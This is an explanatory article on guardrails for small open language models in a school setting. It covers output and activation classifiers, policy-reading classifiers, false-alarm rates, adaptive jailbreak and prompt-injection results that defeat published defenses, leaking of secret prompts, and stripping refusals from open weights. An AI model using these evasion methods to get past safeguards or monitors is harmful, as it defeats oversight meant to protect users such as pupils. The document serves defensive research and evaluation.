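A filter that checks only the prompt can miss harmful exchanges. Some harmless-looking questions lead to harmful answers, and a conversation that escalates gradually may never contain one plainly bad prompt. Checking the answer as well should catch more, but it delays the reply if the program waits for the complete answer before checking it.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open classifier with 0.8 billion parameters that checks an answer while the assistant is writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. The program stops the answer if one estimate reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. Estimates of 0.20, 0.75, 0.40, 0.72 and 0.81 would stop it at the fifth token, because 0.72 and 0.81 are the first two in a row to reach 0.70. The 0.975 threshold catches short harmful answers,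 and the 0.70 threshold catches answers that gradually become harmful.

The first version of the classifier based its labels mostly on the question. When Lenin and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9 percent of the pairs correctly. In its training data, 98 percent of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could usually get the label right without using the answer. The researchers trained it further on 106,043 new answers, including many that turned harmful partway through, and averaged the weights of the two versions. False alarms fell by 38 percent. A developer who tests an answer classifier only on ordinary data could easily miss this fault.

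This check takes a fraction of a millisecond per token on a data-center processor and would take longer on a phone. Running it alongside a 3-billion-parameter assistant would increase the computation per token by roughly a quarter.

*GUARD-SLM* describes a check that uses less computation and needs no second language model. It passes the assistant's own activations (its internal numbers) for the last token of the prompt, at one chosen layer, to a support vector machine, a simple classifier that finds a boundary between two groups of points. If the point falls on the harmful side, the program refuses before the model writes anything. On Llama-2-7B, the check stopped every attack from eight of nine jailbreak methods and over 99 percent from the ninth.

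The detector may not do as well against a new kind of attack, since its training data included examples of all nine methods. It also recognized most of these jailbreaks almost perfectly from the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, but its accuracy on plain harmful requests at that layer was 53 percent or less. It was probably detecting each attack's characteristic wording rather than the harm in the request. At later layers, accuracy on plain requests rose to 99.5 percent for Llama-2 but only 93.5 percent for Vicuna. All three models in these tests had 7 billion parameters. The second school would also have to train a new detector for its own model.

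Another approach is to have a small model answer the prompt first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, rely on the fact that a jailbreak written for a large model often works on a tiny one. Their system sends each prompt to a "draft" model with 125 or 135 million parameters, which writes 20 answers that the user never sees. Llama Guard 2 checks each answer together with the prompt, and if it flags more than 15 percent of them, the system rejects the prompt. The threshold can be this low because the draft model almost never writes anything harmful in response to an ordinary question.

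This reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4 percent compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the prompt alone. The reduction was 57 percent for GCG but under 8 percent for AutoDAN. Both systems accepted 98 percent of harmless prompts.

Anyone can reuse this design with any assistant, since it needs only public models and doesn't read or change the assistant's weights. But Cai and colleagues built it to protect models with up to 72 billion parameters, where it saves the computation of generating a long answer that a filter would then discard. The school's assistant has 3 billion parameters and Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion, so the early warning would take more computation than the answer.

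### Why most alerts are false

The error rates of these filters look low, but harmful prompts are rare in a school. Suppose pupils send the homework assistant 100,000 prompts in a year and 100 of them are attacks. Suppose also that a filter catches 87 percent of attacks, as LiteLMGuard roughly did, and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless prompts, the limit that NeuralTrust used when it set Prompt Guard's threshold. Then:

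True alerts = 0.87 × 100 = 87

False alerts = 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

Share of alerts that are real = 87 ÷ (87 + 999) = 8 percent

More than nine in ten alerts concern a pupil who did nothing wrong, because there are 999 harmless prompts for every attack. The next table holds the detection rate at 87 percent and varies only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
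|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 4.3% | 4,296 | 2% |
| 33.9% | 33,866 | 0.3% |

The 4.3 percent is the smaller HaloGuard's average false-alarm rate on public test sets. These contain many borderline prompts, so its rate on ordinary homework might be lower. The 33.9 percent comes from Prompt Guard. NeuralTrust chose the classifier's threshold to keep false alarms at or below 1 percent on its own data, then tried the classifier on nine outside test sets. The classifier flagged 33.9 percent of the prompts in one set, which consists entirely of harmless prompts that are hard to tell from attacks, and 83.4 percent of the harmless prompts in another. NeuralTrust publishes these figures with the model and advises users to reset the threshold on their own traffic. The second school can copy the classifier, but it can't count on the advertised false-alarm rate.

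Whether 999 false alerts matter depends on what the program does with them. If it asks the pupil to rephrase the question, pupils face a small annoyance on one harmless question in a hundred. If it reports the pupil to a teacher, the school will wrongly accuse hundreds of children.

A second, more careful check can remove many of the false alerts. Suppose a better classifier reads only the 1,086 flagged prompts and, to use invented rates, confirms 90 percent of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false alerts. This leaves 78 true alerts and 50 false ones, but misses nine more attacks. Since the second classifier reads only about one prompt in a hundred, it can be much slower than the first. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and a larger model that reasons about written rules reviews it.

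### Classifiers that read the policy

OpenAI released an open version of that larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labeled training examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer supplies the policy along with the content to check, and the model writes out its reasoning before classifying the content under that policy. A developer who disagrees with the verdict can read the reasoning, find the sentence in the policy that led to it and rewrite that sentence, whereas correcting a traditional classifier requires new examples and more training.

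The models come in two sizes, 20b and 120b, and the Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. OpenAI developed them with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an organization that promotes shared safety software. ROOST calls the approach "bring your own policy". For example, a gaming forum can use it to find posts about cheating, which no general safety classifier would cover.

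OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting a result as correct only if every verdict was right. This is a strict standard, since a model that is right 95 percent of the time on each of six policies, with independent errors, would pass only 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). On this test, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard beat the ordinary gpt-oss models and gpt-5-thinking, a much more general OpenAI model. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user messages, they did slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI ran these comparisons itself, and the multi-policy test uses its own internal data.

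OpenAI describes two limits of using a model that reads a written policy. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still be more accurate on a particular risk, so the policy-reading model is most useful when a deployer has few examples or the rules change often. The model is also slow and takes a lot of computing power, because it writes out its reasoning before it reaches a verdict. In some of OpenAI's product launches, this kind of safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of all computing power.

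gpt-oss-safeguard is too large for most phones. OpenAI's page for the model on the hub, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists 21 billion parameters for the smaller version and 117 billion for the larger. The smaller version uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, which saves time, but the device still has to store all 21 billion. At 4 bits each, they take up 10.5 gigabytes, seven times as much as the school's assistant. More extreme compression, like PrismML's of a 27-billion-parameter model, could shrink the file further but might make the model's judgments worse. The larger version needs a data-center processor. The school could perhaps run the smaller one on its server as a second check, but a pupil whose phone is offline could not use it.

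Smaller classifiers that accept a policy written by the deployer are beginning to appear. Lenin and colleagues list two, Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, and Nemotron-3.5-Safety, with 4 billion. Either would be a more realistic choice for a laptop.

Policy prompts have a milder form of the transfer problem that defensive prompts have, because a model still has to interpret them. A policy that works with gpt-oss-safeguard may get different verdicts from a 3-billion-parameter classifier. However, two schools with different assistants can both download the same classifier, so that the same model interprets the policy in both places. A classifier also has defaults of its own, which probably determine its verdicts where a policy is vague. At a workshop in December 2025, one team ran gpt-oss-safeguard on controversial statements without any policy to find out which ones it would approve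 of by default.

### Six policies for teenagers

OpenAI's policies for protecting teenagers, released in March 2026, are the clearest example of a written safeguard published for reuse. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), even experienced teams struggle to turn a broad aim such as "keep teenagers safe" into rules precise enough for a classifier, which can leave gaps in protection or produce filters that block far too much. OpenAI therefore wrote the rules as prompts that developers can give directly to gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model. The six policies cover graphic violence, explicit sexual material, unhealthy ideas about the body, risky stunts and dares, romantic or violent role-play, and things that teenagers are too young to buy.

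Common Sense Media, which works on children and media, and everyone.ai helped to decide what the policies should cover, how to structure the prompts and how to treat borderline cases. Those are the parts that a school would find hardest to write for itself. A much shorter policy on dangerous challenges, invented here to show the structure, might look like this:

- **Scope:** content about stunts or dares that could seriously injure the person who tries them.
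- **Violation:** instructions for the stunt, encouragement to try it, or advice on hiding it from adults.
- **Allowed:** news reports, warnings, first aid and explanations of why the stunt is dangerous.
- **Borderline cases:** a request for a "safer version" is a violation. A question about what happened to someone who tried it is allowed.
- **Output:** "violation" or "allowed", with the rule that decided it.

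Most of the effort in writing a policy goes into the borderline cases. If the policy leaves them out, a classifier may flag a question from a worried pupil who asks whether a friend's stunt could kill someone. The same wording would help much less in the homework assistant's system prompt, where a small model would have to apply the rules and answer the question at the same time.

A developer can adapt such a policy by changing a few lines. The policy on violent roleplay could interfere with a drama class rehearsing *Macbeth*, so the school might add scenes from set texts to the list of allowed content. It could also write its own policy against producing whole essays for pupils, which no general safety classifier would enforce. Other organizations can add to the set, as everyone.ai has done with an initial policy on chatbots that encourage exclusive relationships or too much reliance on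 them. These risks lie more in how the assistant behaves than in any single piece of content.

OpenAI also invites people to translate the policies. A school could translate a policy or apply the English version to pupils' messages in another language, but either approach may not work as well as applying an English policy to English messages. Participants in the December workshop tested policies and prompts in other languages for humanitarian aid, and the results raised questions about how much of each language the model had seen in training. In an early version of HaloGuard's training data, only the harmful examples had been translated, and the classifier learned to treat unfamiliar scripts as suspicious. It confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". A translated policy therefore needs testing on both harmless and harmful messages in the new language.

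OpenAI calls the six policies a starting point and says they don't include all of its internal rules. It gave no error rates for them in the announcement, so a school that adopts one doesn't know how many harmless questions it will flag. The school could find out by labeling a few hundred real questions by hand and comparing those labels with the classifier's. After any change to the policy, it should run the same questions again, because a sentence added to fix one mistake can cause others. If it publishes the labeled questions with the revised policy, the next school can start with a policy that has already been tested.

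Anyone who uses open models for online safety can join the ROOST Model Community, which ROOST launched together with gpt-oss-safeguard. Members share policies, test results and feedback on the models through a public repository. *Open Collaboration in Action* (Chang, Jernite and Shen) describes the community's first workshop, in December 2025, where 75 people from companies, universities and nonprofits tried out open safety models. Some teams compared successive versions of a policy, and others attacked the classifier with jailbreaks such as Crescendo. By then, people were downloading gpt-oss-safeguard more than 40,000 times a month.

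ROOST promises in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that the model will remain a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". A school can build on it without worrying that a company will close the service. But copies of a faulty policy or classifier are just as permanent, and only people who check for a correction will get it.

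## Does publishing a defense help attackers more than defenders?

When a school publishes a defensive prompt or a classifier, attackers can download it as easily as other schools can. A pupil who practices jailbreaks at home on a copy of the school's model can then test them against the school's filter too, as many times as they like. Security specialists have argued about this kind of openness for more than a century, and most favor it, but their reasons only partly apply to language models.

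### The case for openness

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy, and that it should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, which the users can change, has to stay secret. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a design can make it harder to attack. But they argue against relying on secrecy, because it gives the design's owner false confidence and hides the design from outsiders who might have reported its flaws.

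Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, turn this argument into a mathematical game. Hackers choose which systems to examine. Examining an open system costs nothing, and examining a closed one costs something. Honest hackers report a flaw so that someone can fix it, while criminals exploit or sell it and usually earn more. In simplified form, a hacker weighs:

Expected gain = chance of finding the flaw first × reward − cost of looking

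Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to an honest hacker and 100 to a criminal, each has a 0.2 chance of finding it first, and looking at the closed system costs 5 (the numbers are invented). The honest hacker's expected gain is 0.2 × 10 − 5 = −3, and the criminal's is 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15, so only the criminal looks. If looking costs nothing, both look. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, an honest one is more likely to be first to find a flaw in an open system than in a closed one.

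The proof assumes that the flaws honest hackers find get fixed. Park and Park note that AI tools now find flaws faster than people can fix them. They argue that this could strengthen their result, because honest hackers have less reason to put effort into examining a closed system. But an honest discovery is also less useful to everyone else if the flaw stays unfixed, and their model leaves out what happens after a discovery.

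### No key, and often no fix

A defensive prompt has no separate key, so a school can't change one secret part and keep the rest. A good cipher stays secure after publication because trying every key would take more computation than anyone has, but an attacker only has to find one of the many wordings that get past a defensive prompt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defense doesn't have the kind of security that cryptography provides if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. Kerckhoffs's principle sets a standard for defenses to meet, and publishing a defense that doesn't meet it won't make the defense stronger.

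Fixes are also harder to make and distribute for AI models than for ordinary software. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that openness suits ordinary software because a patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. They doubt this holds for much AI research, and give faked voices and machine-written news as examples. A defensive prompt has similar problems. Rewording it may stop one jailbreak but leave many similar ones working, and the schools that copied the old text won't receive the new one.

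One reason not to release detectors freely is that attackers can use them to filter their own output. Researchers used a detector to filter the output of Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles. The articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the researchers retrained the detector on many of them. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a more recent safety classifier, acknowledges that attackers could study what the classifier flags and develop better ways to evade it.

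McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, measured how much rehearsal helps attackers. They guarded Qwen3-14B with one classifier that checked requests and another that checked answers, and set the thresholds so strictly that the system refused 15 percent of harmless requests. An existing attack based on persuasion never succeeded on a set of extremely harmful requests. An attack designed for layered defenses succeeded 71 percent of the time when the attackers could query the system and see which layer had blocked them. When they prepared the attack on a stand-in system, without querying the target, it succeeded 33 percent of the time.

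A published classifier is more useful to an attacker than a stand-in, because it is the real thing.

### Attacks that take the defense into account

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defense. Xiong and colleagues tested Defensive Prompt Patch and competing defenses against adaptive attacks, which they prepared with each defense in place. They changed some of the attacks between the ordinary and adaptive tests, so the table shows the average attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for only the attacks used in both (three for Llama-2 and five for Mistral).

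| Defense | Llama-2-7B: ordinary | Llama-2-7B: adaptive | Mistral-7B: ordinary | Mistral-7B: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive Prompt Patch | 5 | 13 | 2 | 51 |
| Self-Reminder | 11 | 23 | 47 | 81 |
| Goal Prioritization | 19 | 46 | 26 | 73 |
| Robust Prompt Optimization | 30 | 48 | – | – |
| Llama-2's official safety prompt | – | – | 48 | 97 |

Defensive Prompt Patch has the lowest attack success rate in every column, so some defenses still work better than others against adaptive attacks. But a school that read only the result for ordinary attacks on Mistral would expect one attack in fifty to succeed, when an attacker who knows the defense succeeds half the time.

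Ordinary tests can also miss large differences between versions of one defense. On Llama-2, the position of the patch made only a small difference against ordinary GCG attacks. But patches placed before the user's message let through 57 percent of adaptive ones, compared with 15 percent for patches placed after it.

Xiong and colleagues reran existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried much harder. They attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero. They tuned automated searches to each defense, allowed plenty of computation, and held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. For most of the defenses, the ASR rose above 90 percent:

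- Robust Prompt Optimization let through 96 to 98 percent of attacks, about twice the adaptive rate that Xiong and colleagues had measured on Llama-2.
- Two defensive prompts against prompt injection had ASRs as low as 1 percent with fixed attacks and above 95 percent with adaptive ones.
- MetaSecAlign, a model whose developers trained it to resist injection, went from 2 to 96 percent.
- Three of the four detectors they tested let through more than 90 percent of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 percent. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

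On a selected subset of these tests, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could fail but didn't measure the effort required. A pupil with only an afternoon has far fewer resources than the researchers had. The researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which are probably most of what a school will see.

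*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published defenses against instructions hidden in the material a model reads, using a small model, Qwen3-4B. The most effective fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average, and the most effective adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 percent of the time. Part of this 20.1-point gap may come from the choice of test cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable. The gap was 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

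The defense from He and colleagues trains the model to check that each action serves the user's task, and it kept the success rate of every adaptive attack they used below 10 percent. A stronger attacker might do better. Their attacks beat three other defenses, PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and MELON, at most half the time, while Nasr and colleagues, working mostly with other models, beat the same three between 71 and 96 percent of the time.

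Defenses that read a model's activations have also failed such tests. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers systematically got past them by making the activations for a harmful request look like those for a harmless one. The activation detectors for small models may share this weakness.

One kind of defense did withstand attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attempts to extract secrets from the model, across nine configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets out in 15,000 attacks. But a program can search an answer for a known password much more easily than it can recognize dangerous advice, so this result doesn't help much against jailbreaks.

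### How much would secrecy help?

The best evidence on whether secrecy would prevent these failures comes from MELON, a defense that runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt that attackers aren't supposed to know. Nasr and colleagues beat it 76 percent of the time without knowing how it worked and 95 percent with full knowledge, so secrecy stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Google's proprietary Model Armor was one of the detectors that let through more than 90 percent of attacks, though the attackers could see its confidence in each verdict.

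A secret defensive prompt can also leak, because the model reads it as text, like any other secret it is given. In the test with nine configurations, the researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings, and all three revealed every secret they had been given. A model with 3 billion parameters is unlikely to be better at keeping its prompt secret.

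Anyone who keeps a defense secret also has to test it alone. The technician at the first school can't recruit 500 attackers, and may learn of a fault only when a pupil exploits it. The second school can't reuse the defense, so it has to write its own prompt.

For a school, therefore, publication probably does more good than harm. A persistent attacker will often get through either way, and publication lets other people find the failures and reuse what works. A service that watches its logs and closes suspicious accounts has more to lose from publication, because attackers can practice privately and avoid the failed attempts that would have given them away. Such a service could share its classifier and keep an extra local check private. This is consistent with the view of Hall and colleagues, who accept secrecy as one measure among several.

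### The same classifier everywhere

If a thousand schools run the same classifier with the same threshold, a prompt that evades it at one school will work at all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this as algorithmic monoculture, in which many people rely on one model and its occasional errors become systemic.

The prompt also has to work on the assistant behind the classifier, and the schools may run different assistants. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks tuned to one model often fail on another because they fit the first too closely. They estimated how much each part of a prompt influenced a model's reading of the user's intent. In one GCG prompt, the added string accounted for 63 percent of the influence on Llama-2-7B, the model it was made for, but only 35 percent on Llama-2-13B,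 which could still pick out the harmful words. But they also built an attack that transfers better, so the schools can't count on different assistants to protect them.

If the thousand schools were divided evenly among five classifiers, a bypass that works on only one of them could affect only about 200 schools. But someone would have to test and maintain all five classifiers, and each would have only a fifth as many users to notice its faults.

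Each school could instead run two classifiers and block whatever either one flags. If each misses 10 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1 percent of attacks get past both. In practice the errors overlap. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different companies can share training data and design choices, and so fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among programs written by five models gave less than half of the improvement in reliability that independent errors would have given.

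The second classifier also takes more memory and adds false alarms. If each classifier independently flags 1 percent of harmless prompts, the pair flags nearly 2 percent. The school in the earlier example, with 100,000 prompts a year, would get about 2,000 false alerts instead of 999.

Each combination of guardrails and model also needs its own test. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a study of AI operators in simulated control rooms, found that the same guardrails could lower the attack success rate for one family of models and raise it for another, although the largest effect came from a single run. It also lists problems with using a panel of different models, including delay, settling disagreements and attackers targeting the weakest model.

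### Releasing the attacks

Retesting a defense requires attacks, and large collections of them are already public. NeuralTrust tested its classifier, Prompt Guard OSS Small, on prompts including 6,576 successful entries from the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt and 902 jailbreaks from JailbreakBench. Such collections let people compare defenses on the same prompts. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their attack methods, but think it would be more dangerous to leave developers trusting defenses that only appear to work.

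Publishing working jailbreak prompts saves attackers from having to invent them. Shevlane and Dafoe reason that a publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use its contents but not to discover them themselves. By that reasoning, ready-made jailbreaks help the largest group of attackers, since anyone can paste them. Code that searches for new jailbreaks takes more skill and computing power to use, but it also works against defenses that don't exist yet.

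A public collection of attack prompts also becomes less useful as a test. Once developers train their classifiers on it, a high score may show only that the classifier recognizes old attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Testers can hold some prompts back, but then outsiders can't check the result.

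Security researchers usually report a flaw to the developer privately and publish it after a delay, often about a month for software. AI developers have tried similar delays with models. OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2 in 2019, and two master's students soon published a replica. The Grover team gave its larger models only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later.

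A delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare a fix. Whoever wrote a shared defensive prompt could revise it before the attack becomes public. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can also choose how much to release and to whom. For example, researchers could publish the success rates at once but give the working attack prompts only to developers and other testers until a fix is ready.

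### What to publish with a defense

Security engineers normally state which attackers a system should withstand and what it doesn't protect against. Anyone who shares a defense for a language model could do the same in a short record, along with what others need to repeat the tests. The record should include an adaptive test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes one in which the attacker knows the defense's rules and tunes the attack to them. The testers would also measure how much useful work the system still does and how much delay the defense adds.

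The table fills in such a record for Prompt Guard OSS Small, using the page that NeuralTrust published with it.

| Item | What NeuralTrust gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | A user who types a jailbreak or a direct prompt injection | What the attacker knows, and how many attempts are allowed |
| Model version and chat template | Base model, size, 512-token limit and a test date of August 26, 2026 | An exact identifier for the tested version (the classifier reads plain text, so it needs no chat template) |
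| Full text or weights | The weights | The training data, which are private |
| License | MIT | Nothing |
| Decision threshold | Flag a prompt if the jailbreak probability is at least about 0.207 | Nothing |
| ASR | Share of attacks missed: 4 to 21 percent on eight test sets | Confidence intervals, and the ASR of an assistant behind the classifier |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless prompts flagged: 9 to 83 percent on five test sets | Confidence intervals |
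| Adaptive test | Nothing | The whole test |
| Known failures | Not designed for long texts, whole conversations or instructions hidden in documents; untested outside nine languages | Examples of prompts it gets wrong |
| Contact | Nothing | An address for reporting a bypass |
| Version history | Nothing | A dated list of changes |

The threshold is easy to overlook. Many programs would use 0.5 by default, which NeuralTrust warns won't reproduce its results. Readers can work out the missing intervals because NeuralTrust gives the size of each test set. For the 339 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, for example, the interval is 29 to 39 percent. But readers can't check whether any of the public test prompts were also in the private training data.

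The lack of an adaptive test matters most. The open detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated were also small text classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, so NeuralTrust's may well have the same weakness.

Hall and colleagues cite Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is more secure only if people study it and its developers fix the faults promptly. NeuralTrust's page showed 12 downloads in the previous month and listed no address for reporting a bypass.

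## What changes when anyone can download and alter the weights?

Every defense described so far depends on someone who wants the model to behave safely. The school's technician writes the defensive prompt, installs the classifier and keeps both running because the school wants a safe assistant. Someone who downloads the same Llama model to misuse it has no reason to do any of this, and Meta has no way to make them.

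### What the developer gives up

Anyone who runs an open model can switch off its external filters and undo its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies or monitor their use. Casper and colleagues add that it is often hard to find out how far a model has spread or what harm it has done, which makes the risks difficult to study.

A license doesn't stop people from using downloaded weights in ways it forbids. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's license forbade it. The paper also notes that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that monitoring is difficult and emphasizes safeguards before release.

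Fixes also reach users slowly. Suppose Meta found a serious fault in Llama-3.2-3B and published corrected weights within a week. The volunteer who quantized the original would have to quantize the new version, and the technician would have to notice it, download it and test it. If either did nothing, the school would keep using the faulty model. An attacker who found the fault useful would keep the old file. Casper and colleagues also warn that when many people have handled a model, it becomes harder to decide who is accountable for harm.

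The clearest harm so far comes from image generators, not language models. According to research that Casper and colleagues cite, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A shared prompt or classifier therefore protects a willing deployer from its users, but it doesn't restrain the deployer. The table shows how someone who has the weights can get around each kind of safeguard.

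| Safeguard | Who provides it | What a hostile deployer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt | The deployer | Leave it out |
| Safety classifier | The deployer | Not run it |
| Refusals learned in training | The developer | Alter the weights, or find a copy that someone else has altered |
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | The developer | Supply the missing knowledge |

Anything that slows down a hostile deployer therefore has to be in the weights before release.

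### What the refusals hold back

The risk from removing a model's refusals depends on what the model can do without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, each as released and again with its safeguards removed.

A direct test would ask for real help with a weapon and check the answers, but the researchers know of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous. They multiplied two easier measurements instead:

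Effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests fulfilled × share of proxy questions answered correctly

The dangerous requests are about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The proxy questions are multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of related knowledge that is harmless in itself. The safety gap is the model's score without safeguards minus its score with them.

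The 1-billion-parameter Llama answered about 55 percent of the proxy questions on biology correctly, and the 405-billion-parameter one about 85 percent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed these figures, so the safety training had made the models refuse dangerous requests without removing any of their knowledge. Most of the models fulfilled fewer than 5 percent of these requests with safeguards and up to 95 percent without them.

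If the smallest and largest models both reached 95 percent, their scores would be 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 and 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81. With safeguards in place, nearly every Llama scored below 0.05, whatever its size. A developer who tested only the safeguarded model would miss most of the difference between a small model and a very large one. Few developers seem to test tampered versions. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found such tests for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

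The small models probably have even less to reveal than a score of 0.52 suggests. Each proxy question has four options, so guessing gets a quarter of them right. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option, which takes no knowledge of biology, scores 46 percent on the biology questions. The 1-billion-parameter Llama scored only nine points higher.

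Knowing a fact is also much easier than guiding somebody through a long project. Fine-tuning away the safeguards typically lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, and the smallest models lost the most. This is only limited reassurance, because another removal method left the quality of the answers almost unchanged. The researchers studied only two model families, but the gap grew with model size in both.

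For now, a 1- or 3-billion-parameter model without refusals is much less useful for planning a biological attack than a large one would be. It can still be used for harms that take little skill, such as scams and encouragement of self-harm.

### Why "small" won't stay harmless

Özcan and colleagues call the number of parameters an imperfect guide to a model's abilities and risks. It becomes a worse guide over time because developers keep getting more ability out of the same number of parameters, for example through distillation. Compression also lets larger models run on the same devices. PrismML's 27-billion-parameter model, for example, runs on an iPhone.

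The best open models, which are mostly large, trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If small models follow after a further delay, an ability that only a few companies control today could reach laptops within a few years. Nobody has measured that further delay for dangerous abilities in particular.

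A developer therefore can't assume that a new 3-billion-parameter model is harmless because the last one was. Each model needs its own test with the safeguards removed. An older model won't gain new abilities by itself, but Casper and colleagues point out that later techniques, such as longer reasoning, can make it more capable than its developer advertised.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusals are fragile because the weights still contain the knowledge they are meant to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep that knowledge out of the weights. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text about biology that could help someone make a weapon and others without it.

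The filter began with a list of suspicious terms. A program flagged every document containing at least two of them, about 8 percent of the main training data. The strict version removed all of these documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

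The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the dangerous topics, they scored near chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about those topics, in roughly 10,000 steps. The models still resisted substantially, whereas safeguards added after training had seldom survived more than a few dozen steps.

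Filtering also withstood accidental damage. Circuit breaking, an older safeguard, trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the filtered models gained no harmful knowledge. This matters to honest deployers too, because a school that fine-tuned its assistant on its own lessons could weaken the refusals without meaning to.

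The attack was cheap in absolute terms. It ran for about 17 hours on two data-center processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be harder to get than the computing time. WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its collection of relatively harmless documents and questions, and a dangerous collection might require rare expertise. But once one person has assembled such a collection, others can copy it.

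The best evidence on small models comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filter works on single tokens, so it can remove one medical sentence from a news article and leave the rest.

The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on this token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It did a little worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in subjects further from medicine. Fine-tuning could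 restore the medical knowledge, but this took 13 times as much text as reversing an unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

The effect grew with model size, so the smallest models benefit least. Even so, a model with 1.8 billion parameters is well within the size a phone can run.

Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, even though it knew less about medicine. It did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. It seems to have learned to refuse whatever was unfamiliar. However, it had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily have it answer questions about neurology and refuse those about infectious disease.

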